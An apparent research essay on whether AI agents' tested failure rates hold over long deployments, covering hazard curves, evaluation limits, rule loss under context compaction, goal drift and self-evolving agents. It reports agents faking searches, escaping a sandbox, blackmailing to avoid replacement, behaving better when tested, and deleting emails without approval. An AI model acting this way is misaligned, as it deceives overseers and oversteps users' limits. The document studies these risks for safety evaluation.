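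A harder test compares the simulation with the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better overall. It did better in the categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in eight of 11. Those categories matter most to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is worse in some respect.

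The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one. They calculate that a perfect copy of the real setting would have reduced the largest error in any category to a factor of about 2.5.

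Such a copy is harder to build for agents, because their tools act on files and services that keep changing. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a language model to imitate the tools and gave it access to the original session and a matching copy of the code. When another model tried to pick out the real continuation, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

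The ChatGPT forecasts score only the next response, so they can't include a problem that the new model creates in one response and makes worse over the following ten. Williams and colleagues say that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments, but an agent that works for days takes far more steps than that after the replay stops.

Replaying conversations also doesn't by itself make rare failures more likely to appear. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which would combine realistic queries with importance sampling.

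### More queries and longer runs

These methods extrapolate to more queries, more severe behaviour or rarer failures, but not to later times within a run. If the company uses importance sampling on one-hour episodes and estimates that the file agent makes a wrongful deletion in one episode in a billion, that estimate covers only the first hour of a continuous run.

If the company treats the hours of a long run as the queries in an extreme-value forecast and uses the first 1,000 to predict the riskiest of the next 99,000, it assumes that the later hours come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. That is unlikely when the agent's notes and files keep changing. Splitting can help testers find rare failures late in a run, because they can save an agent's state after 100 hours and make many copies of the riskiest cases, but they still have to run or simulate the later hours.

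## Does a failure rate measured in tests hold later in deployment?

Suppose the company runs many copies of its file agent for 30 days each, and 1% of the runs contain a wrongful deletion. Even if that figure is accurate, it may not predict how the agent will perform over its first year, because the hazard may change as the agent keeps running and deployment may produce situations that never came up in the trials.

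### Constant, falling and rising hazards

Statisticians often describe a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, in which the probability of surviving to time t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Each of the three agents in the table fails in 1% of 30-day runs.

| Hazard | Failure within 30 days | Within 1 year | Within 10 years |
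|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 1% | 3.4% | 10.5% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 1% | 11.5% | 70.6% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1% | 77% | Nearly 100% |

Testers who see enough failures can tell these agents apart by when the failures happen. Half of them come in the first 7.5 days if the hazard is falling, the first 15 if it is constant and the first 21 if it is rising. But this gives the shape only up to day 30. In the notation used earlier, the probability of surviving m steps beyond a test of T steps is

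S_(T+m) = S_T × (1 − h_(T+1)) × … × (1 − h_(T+m)).

Runs of length T give information about S_T, the chance of surviving to step T, but not about the chance of failure at any later step. For any agent, there could be a second one that behaves identically for T steps and then empties the archive at step T + 1. Both produce the same runs of length T with the same probabilities, so no number of such runs can distinguish them. Without an assumption about how the hazard changes over time, the chance of surviving to step T + m could be anything from zero to S_T.

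If we assume only that the hazard never rises, then S(t) is at least S(T)^(t/T) for every later time t. The file agent's chance of a failure in its first year is then at most 11.5%, which is the chance if the hazard is constant.

### Two faults that waited for a clock

A hazard can stay at zero for a long time and then jump. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted tenths of a second since start-up and multiplied the count by 1/10 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer used a slightly wrong value, and the error in the computed time grew in proportion to the running time.

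After eight hours the clock was off by 0.0275 seconds, which moved the window where the radar looked for the missile by 55 metres. After 100 hours the error was 0.34 seconds and the window was off by 687 metres. The investigators calculated that the radar would look in the wrong place after about 20 hours, and the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours.

A thousand eight-hour tests would have given 8,000 hours of exposure without a failure from this cause, but measuring the window's position in any one of them could have revealed the fault. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users reported that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so after 20 hours it reaches 50% and a target at the centre of the window falls outside it. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and the corrected software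 reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The US Federal Aviation Administration described another such fault in a 2015 airworthiness directive for the Boeing 787. A software counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If the four main units started up at the same time, the aircraft loses all its alternating current, even in flight. The 248 days matches a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2^31/100 seconds, or 248.6 days.

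A counter can near its limit without affecting anything else, so 247 days of normal output would give no warning. Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and the FAA told operators to switch the power off at least every 120 days.

### Ord's half-life

For AI agents, the best-known proposal about the shape of the hazard concerns failures to finish a task. It uses data from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on how long skilled people need for each task and how often an agent completes it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks it has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated these horizons from 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of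 15 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task requires. If T50 is the 50% horizon, its success rate on tasks of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T50).

If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, its 50% horizon (T50) works like a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives 19 minutes, not far from the measured 15. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them. He found that his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two, but he had not compared them formally.

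People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, but the actual rate there was above 20%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value for six hours.)

Later fits gave evidence against a constant hazard for agents too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton fitted Weibull curves and found a shape parameter k of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people, where a k below 1 means that the hazard falls over time. Ord then changed his view and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The results of Kwa and colleagues also suggest a declining hazard. They found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.8 to 0.6.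 A constant hazard would give a ratio of 3.1.

But such a curve can fall slowly even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose an agent's half-life is four hours on the easier half of tasks and 15 minutes on the harder half. It completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, it would complete only 4% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 25%, nearly all of them easier ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Ruiqi Zhao proves that in a standard model of tasks with different difficulties, a fitted shape of k is compatible with any true shape of k or higher within tasks. A fitted k of 0.7 therefore doesn't rule out a rising hazard within each task.

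Repeated runs of the same task give more information, because the difficulty stays the same. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and some evidence that it rises for the leading models. The evidence for a rising hazard disappeared in the newer of two data releases when the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on. That evidence also depends on assuming that an agent performs the first steps of a long task as well as it performs the same steps when they are the whole task.

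Failure rates measured on short chains of steps did not hold for the same steps in longer chains when Zhao tested two open models on simple sums, where each step needs the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. In another experiment with this model, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the chain ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 32 percentage points lower when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

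Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models used no tools and had no environment to change, so the effect on agents may be larger or smaller. Still, failure rates on short jobs may poorly predict the failure rate in even the first hour of a long one.

### Finishing a task and staying safe

A law about how often agents finish tasks may not apply to safety failures. An agent can fail a task by getting stuck, which harms no one, or finish it by breaking a rule. Greater ability can therefore make task failures less likely and safety failures more likely. For example, one OpenAI model escaped its sandbox to publish its results, after earlier models had given up at the same barrier.

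The two kinds of failure may also depend on different measures of time. Ord's hazard depends on the minutes a human would need for the task, whereas the Patriot's error depended on the hours since start-up, however much work the battery had done.

Tested tasks have become much longer since Ord wrote. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's 50% horizon has reached up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. It is the length of task at which an agent fails half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human rather than how long the agent runs. If Ord's model held, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99.9% success only on tasks that take a human a little over two minutes.

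METR does not publish time horizons for very high success rates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort it. Even the 50% horizons depend on uncertain human completion times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so human completion time is a poor measure of difficulty in that range.

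The gap between tests and real work may be larger than any of these corrections. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

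### Gott's argument from past duration

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. In *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (1993), he assumed that an observer comes across it at a random moment in its total lifetime. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If it has lasted for a time t₀, the chance that it lasts at least another t is

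t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, there is a 95% probability that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later.

Littlewood and Strigini derived the same formula from a flat prior on failure rates. After 30 clean days, it gives the file agent about an 8% chance of staying clean for another year.

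The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2008) that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed and that people should use it only for things without an identifiable time scale. For example, if all four main units on a Boeing 787 with the old software have had power for 200 days, the rule gives about an 80% chance that they will run for another 49 days, but the counters will certainly overflow before then.

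An agent has its own time scales, such as how long it takes to fill a disk or how long before a password expires. Testers nearly always observe an agent at the start of its operation, so a test doesn't sample a random moment.

### Situations that the tests never reach

Even if an agent's age has no effect on its failure rate, the rate can change because the agent meets different situations in deployment than in tests. *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (Shuo Liu, ICML 2026) formalises this problem. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on its history, which is everything it has seen and done so far.

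For any safe policy and any set B of histories that can occur in deployment, we can construct an unsafe policy that fails on the histories in B and copies the safe policy on all others. If the tests never reach B, the two policies produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities, so any method of judging transcripts will pass both equally often. The agent that empties the archive at step T + 1 is an example, because a test of T steps ends before the agent fails.

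If each episode reaches B with a small probability ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε episodes to tell the two policies apart with any fixed reliability, as in the rule of three. Suppose the file agent fails when its notes contain two conflicting lists of who owns which files, and such notes occur in 1 test episode in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the company's 3,000 episodes includes this case. The company would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

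After months of continuous work, the agent might have conflicting lists in its notes every day. The company's bound of 1 in 1,000 would still hold for the mix of episodes it tested, but not for the mix the agent now faces.

### How far off the estimate can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates the error that can result. Let ε be the probability that a test input contains a trigger for unsafe behaviour, and δ the higher probability that an input in deployment contains it. Let L be the extra harm that the trigger causes on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an evaluator who sees only the model's responses to m random test inputs, the expected error of the estimated deployment risk is, in the worst case, at least

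(δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that responds identically unless the trigger is present. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the tests contains the trigger, and the evaluator has no information about which model it is testing. The true risks of the two models differ by δL, so any estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of them. The evaluator has an even chance of testing that model, so the expected error in this case is at least δL/4.

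In the file agent's case, ε is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the conflicting lists affect a tenth of its jobs in deployment and always lead to a wrongful deletion, so δ is 0.1 and L is 1. After 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.025 × 0.74, or about 1.9 percentage points. The two models the evaluator has to choose between have failure rates of 0% and 10%, but either would most likely pass all 3,000 tests. After 30,000 tests, the bound falls to about 0.12 percentage points.

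An evaluator who chooses each test based on earlier answers may do better, but not always. Srivastava imagines triggers scattered at random among all possible inputs, so every new query has the same probability ε of containing one. The worst-case error is then at least (εL/4) × (1 − mε). With ε = 1/10,000, m = 1,000 queries and L = 1, this bound is only about 0.00002, because the triggers are, on average, no more common in deployment than in the tests.

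A large gap between the failure rates in tests and deployment can persist despite adaptive testing only if deployment contains something the evaluator cannot produce. Srivastava constructs such a case with cryptography. The model misbehaves only when its input contains two matching codes, and creating a match requires a secret key. Every input in deployment could contain a matching pair, but a tester without the key would practically never guess one.

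This shows that such models are possible, not that ordinary training produces them. Most agents behave similarly in similar situations, so tests with other kinds of conflicting notes would give the company some evidence about how the agent would handle the ownership lists. The bounds describe the worst case when nobody can justify relying on that similarity.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested can pass tests and then behave badly in deployment, even without a secret key. The bad region B then consists of situations that look real to the agent, so running more of the same tests does not help if they all look artificial.

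Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets covering both. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline.

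Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. The two sets of runs may have differed in other ways too.

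Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) provides more direct evidence. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The figures are for models from 2025, so a developer would need to repeat the measurements on its own model.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, another model could not distinguish the real continuation from the simulated one, though a later model may be able to.

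### Assumptions that restore the inference

Shuo Liu uses the term "bridge assumptions" for the premises that connect test histories to deployment histories. Developers can justify them by testing more kinds of situations, by restricting what the agent can do, or by using trusted evidence that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

One such assumption is that the tests cover what deployment will contain. Suppose no kind of situation is more than c times as common in deployment as in the tests, and the agent's failure rate within each kind is the same in both settings. Its overall failure rate in deployment is then at most c times its overall failure rate in the tests. If c is 20, the company's bound of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 50. In the example with conflicting lists, c is 1,000, so the bound becomes 100% and is useless.

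The company can estimate c by comparing logs from a limited early deployment with its test logs. If a classifier can easily tell the two sets of logs apart, they probably overlap little. If deployment includes a kind of situation that the tests lack, c is infinite and the company has to add tests for it. The comparison may still miss differences that the logs don't record.

To check whether the agent behaves better in tests, developers can replay real work or suppress the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic did. They can also look for the trigger inside the model. Srivastava analyses a probe, a program that uses the model's internal activity to detect whether the trigger condition is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time both when the trigger is active and when it is not, his formula shows that about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage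 point with 95% confidence. Fewer might also be enough, but the samples must include inputs from deployment. Developers also need to know how accurate the probe is on triggers that they may never have seen.

The assumption that early steps go equally well in short and long jobs is easier to check. Zhao recommends giving the agent short and long versions of the same job and recording whether it is still correct at a fixed point shared by both. If length makes no difference and the runs are independent, either version is equally likely to have the higher success rate. Testers can therefore compare the average gap in success rates across jobs with the averages they get by randomly flipping the signs of the individual gaps.

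The deployed system must also be the one that the company tested. The LessWrong article *the name is not the model* describes two routes that offered a model under the same name, but a safety result from one route did not hold on the other. Recording the exact configuration and rerunning part of the tests on the live service would catch many such differences. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which proposes a safety procedure for groups of agents, calls for a new certification whenever the model, its prompt, its resources or the rules of the deployment change.

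No test of length T can check the assumption that the hazard will not rise after T. The company can run a few copies for longer, but this only moves T further out. It may learn more by measuring quantities that grow during a run, as the Israeli users did with the radar window. It can also search the surrounding software for counters, expiry dates and storage limits, which may reveal more than longer runs would, but the language model itself has no list of limits to inspect. If the company restarts the agent every 30 days and nothing carries over between runs, it does not need to know the hazard beyond day 30.

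## How does agents' behaviour change as they run for longer?

Companies rarely retrain the language model inside an agent while the agent is running, so the model usually stays the same. The agent's behaviour can still change because its context, the text the model reads before choosing each action, changes. Within minutes the context fills with messages and tool results, and within hours it may exceed the model's limit, so a summary has to replace the older part. Over days the agent may collect its own notes and tools, and over weeks it may adapt to other agents that are also changing.

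### Rules from earlier in the conversation

Shen and colleagues, whose proposition gives a condition under which failure is certain, also tested whether models still follow a rule, such as getting approval before deleting any email, when the user returns to a task after an unrelated conversation. They wrote 103 scenarios, varied the length of the unrelated conversation and whether the user repeated the rule at the end, and ran every version five times on each of seven models. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule.

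| | User repeats the rule | Rule appears only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

A long history and a missing reminder together raised the violation rate twelvefold, though neither raised it on its own. In 11.5% of the matched pairs with a long history, GPT-5.5 kept the rule when the user repeated it and broke it when the user did not (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). For the other models, the share ranged from 6.8% for Kimi K2.6 to 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

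The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly ten pages of text, while some current models can take in a million. The rule was therefore still in the context when the agent broke it. The experiment tested only two history lengths, so it cannot show whether the violation rate levels off after ten pages or keeps rising.

Repeating the rule is the simplest remedy, but users gain little from an agent that keeps its history if they have to repeat every rule with every request. Shen and colleagues automated the reminder in a safeguard called STAR-Guard. A language model extracts each rule when the user states it, stores it outside the conversation and adds it back when a related task comes up. Before each proposed action takes effect, a program checks it against the restored rules. If the action would break a rule, the program blocks it or first carries out the missing step.

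With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs with a long history and no reminder. By the rule of three, its violation rate is below about 1 in 170 if all the runs were independent, but only below about 1 in 35 if the five runs of each scenario always had the same outcome. GPT-5.5 also completed 94% of the tasks safely, up from 76%. Four of the other six models still broke rules while completing tasks, in 0.2% to 7.2% of runs.

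The two layers of the safeguard also seem to fail together. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoring the rules cut violations from 31.1% of runs to 4.3%, and checking actions cut them to 2.1%. If the layers failed independently, using both would have cut violations to about 0.3%, but the rate was 1.9%. This is probably because the program can check only the rules that the language model has extracted and matched to the task, so both layers miss any rule that the model misses.

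### A rule that drops out of the summary

Most agents cannot keep their whole history in context. In a process called compaction, the software around the agent has a model write a summary when the context approaches the model's limit, removes the older messages and lets the agent continue from the summary. If the summary omits a rule, that rule is no longer in the context, so the hazard can jump from one step to the next.

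Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured this jump. Each test gives an agent a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company, then a series of ordinary tasks, and then a request that would break the rule. Seven models took nine such tests three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. With the full history in the context, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

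The agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where an AI judge found it in the summary, and in 38% of the 315 where the judge found it missing. In some of these episodes, Chen had added text to the history to push the rule out of the summary, so the figures are evidence of what happens when a summary lacks a rule, not of how often ordinary summaries lack one.

Whether an agent breaks a rule after compaction can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, never broke a rule after compaction in the main test. But when it worked from summaries by another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4, it broke the rule in 53% of runs, compared with 7% with its own summaries. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rule in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the gaps are large.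 If a company tests its agent and later switches to a cheaper model for the summaries, the test results may no longer apply.

GLM-5.1's lack of violations in the main test is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because it covers only 27 episodes. Even if all of them were independent, that would rule out only violation rates above about 10%.

Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation. Violations rose from 0% to 50% for rules such as a spending limit, but only to 6% for general norms such as not destroying a production database, which models often follow without being told to. The file agent's most important rules, about who owns which files and who may approve a deletion, are specific to its organisation and therefore vulnerable to compaction.

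*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of shortening the history from the effect of losing the rules. Five models did four simulated business tasks, such as preparing to undo a software release but waiting for its owner's approval. They worked from the full history, a summary that kept the rules, or a summary that left them out. The models took an unauthorised action in 87% of the 100 runs without the rules, and in none of the 100 runs in each of the other two conditions. The researchers left the rules out on purpose and chose tasks that had already produced many violations, so the 87% measures how much a missing rule can matter in such tasks.

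The 100 runs with a faithful summary had no violations, which rules out violation rates above about 3%. If the five runs of each task and model always had the same outcome, it rules out only rates above about 14%. One reason for caution is that in the same team's experiment on six other tasks, models with all their rules in view still took an unauthorised action in 9.3% of the 300 runs where one was available.

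### How often summaries lose rules

Estimates of how often summaries lose instructions vary widely. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted rules into conversations of mostly about 100,000 tokens and found that the summaries lost 83% of them on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. One AI judge found that 19% of the users' 269 instructions were missing from the next summary, and a second judge put the figure at 24.5%.

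Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues assembled many of their conversations from separate pieces. But when they took 126 rules from real coding tasks instead, none of their summarisers kept more than 29% of them. Most of these summarisers were small open models or simple methods such as keeping the last five messages. A company therefore has to measure the loss on its own system rather than rely on a published rate.

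In the real sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Losing a prohibition is more dangerous than losing a feature request, because the agent may then do something irreversible rather than just build an incomplete program.

The loss barely affects scores on capability benchmarks. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so that some runs had one or two compactions and others more than 15. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on two benchmarks, one on reproducing research papers and the other on rebuilding programs. Results on a third were too noisy to tell. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction, and the drop was clear only on the research papers, where its score fell from about 0.60 to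 0.38.

The researchers' explanation is that the agent can reread its own files to check its progress, whereas a rule the user gave in conversation exists only in that conversation. A developer who checks only whether tasks still succeed after compaction would conclude that compaction is harmless.

An agent that runs for months goes through compaction many times. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule stays lost unless someone restates it. If every compaction had at least some fixed chance of dropping a rule, the rule would be certain to disappear eventually, by the same argument as for a constant hazard. In another test by Chen, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

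One benchmark used by Salle and colleagues gives the agent three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.65 from the 30th, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. If each remaining rule had been as likely to disappear at every later summary as at the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, at least partly because models differ. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5 rules on average, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7. The cheating in this benchmark began before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not cause it to start.

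### Repeating rules and pinning them

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's AI division, reported that an agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues based a test on this incident. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the compaction summary omitted the instruction to wait.

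A tester who stopped every session just before compaction would have seen 100 clean sessions and, by the rule of three, put the failure rate below about 3%. That bound would have been correct for sessions of that length but too low by a factor of ten for slightly longer ones.

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. When that happens, the restated rule conflicts with the summary's description of the task.

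A more thorough remedy is to keep the rules out of compaction. Chen's method, constraint pinning, stores them separately and adds them back word for word after every compaction. The pinned rules took about 47 tokens, and the agents broke none of them in 189 episodes with no deliberate interference. That rules out violation rates above 1.6% if the episodes were independent, and above about 5% if the three repetitions of each test always agreed. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, so pinning did not make them refuse legitimate work.

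Pinning works only for rules that someone has identified as rules. An operator can pin a company policy in advance or put it in the system prompt, which compaction often leaves untouched. But users also mention rules in passing. Wang and colleagues had a second, small model read every user message and copy any rules into a register. The small model copied 90% to 95% of the rules the researchers had inserted. The researchers then asked the main model to choose between two actions, one of which broke a rule. The main model chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the register and about 54% of the time without it, which is little better than guessing.

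A register with these figures would be a large improvement for the file agent, but it would still miss one rule in every ten to twenty. The company itself would have to enter the rules about deletion.

### Goals inherited from an earlier agent

An agent can also stop following instructions that are still in its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift, essentially the share of the fund invested against the stated goal. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, drifted, but newer models from four developers showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

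The researchers then let each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Profit was still the goal in the system prompt, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept pursuing the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it within ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully in that time.

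In a harder version, the system prompt told the agent to reduce emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran those steps and the first ten after the switch, and then a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the correct goal, profit. Most of the other newer models put new money into profitable companies but did not sell the shares they had inherited.

Some of this may be a misunderstanding rather than a change of goal. In the simpler version, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt spelled out that the whole budget counted, including existing holdings. The effect also depends on the task. Most models recovered completely after taking over from GPT-4o-mini when the task was to order the queue in a simulated emergency room. Both settings offered a choice between only two goals, and each model had ten runs with the fund and five with the emergency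 room. Ten runs without drift rule out only drift rates above about 26%.

When a company upgrades the model behind a running agent and keeps the history, the new model may continue its predecessor's mistakes even if it passed every test from a fresh start. An agent's own history can have a similar effect. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new one.

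A short test of obedience would not have identified the vulnerable models. The researchers asked each model for profit in the system prompt, then immediately asked for low emissions in a user message. Outside the GPT family, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt most often, yet it was among the models that drifted most after a takeover.

In Vaid's experiments with cheating agents, most of the influence of earlier cheating disappeared when a fresh agent received only its predecessor's notes. Compaction may therefore protect an agent from bad examples in its history, but it can also remove the agent's rules. Pinning the rules and discarding most of the rest would address both problems, although these studies did not test this combination over long runs.

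### Lessons that teach an agent to act

Some agents, which researchers call self-evolving agents, write lessons from finished tasks into a memory and read the most relevant ones before the next task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up such a memory from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks. On each benchmark, every model carried out more of these requests than it had before. On 100 harmful browser tasks, the share carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

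The researchers attribute the change to the content of the lessons rather than the length of the prompts. When they replaced the lessons with additional instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51% when it had lessons it collected as it worked. The lessons describe how to get things done and seldom when to decline. One advises the agent to focus on the objects it needs for its task and avoid distractions, which is sensible for tidying a kitchen but can also help the agent carry out a request to pour water over an electrical appliance.

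Adding examples of refusals to the memory limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. A similar trade-off would apply to the file agent, which may become too ready to delete files if it remembers only successful clean-ups, but may stop doing its job if it remembers many refusals.

Most of the increase came early, and the curves then levelled off without returning to their starting point. The longest run, of a single model, Qwen3-32B, lasted just over 800 steps. The share of test cases in which it behaved unsafely rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a continuing decline in safety, but three percentage points is only about 20 of the 657 test cases. One such run is weak evidence about the trend, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens over an unlimited period.

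Agents can also rewrite their own instructions and tools. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated personal assistant that had access to its user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The assistant first worked through ordinary tasks, during which it could change one part of itself (its instructions, memory procedures or tools). The researchers then prevented further changes and gave it new tasks in which the habits it had formed might do harm. One assistant, for example, had written a tool that removed private details only on request.

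The agents that had changed themselves completed 47% of the new tasks, compared with 36% for unchanged agents. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. The researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail, so the rule of three cannot be used to conclude that unchanged agents fail less than about 1 time in 240. Over all 3,435 attempts made during the search, the unchanged agents failed 24% and the changed ones 32%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Because the search was aimed at finding failures, neither figure estimates how often users would see them.

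Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning before the agent sends an answer. In a trial with one model, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed from changed instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those that followed from changed tools. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Such a fault may also do nothing until the agent uses the tool in a new situation, so the hazard can jump weeks after the tool changed.

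### Fifteen days in a simulated town

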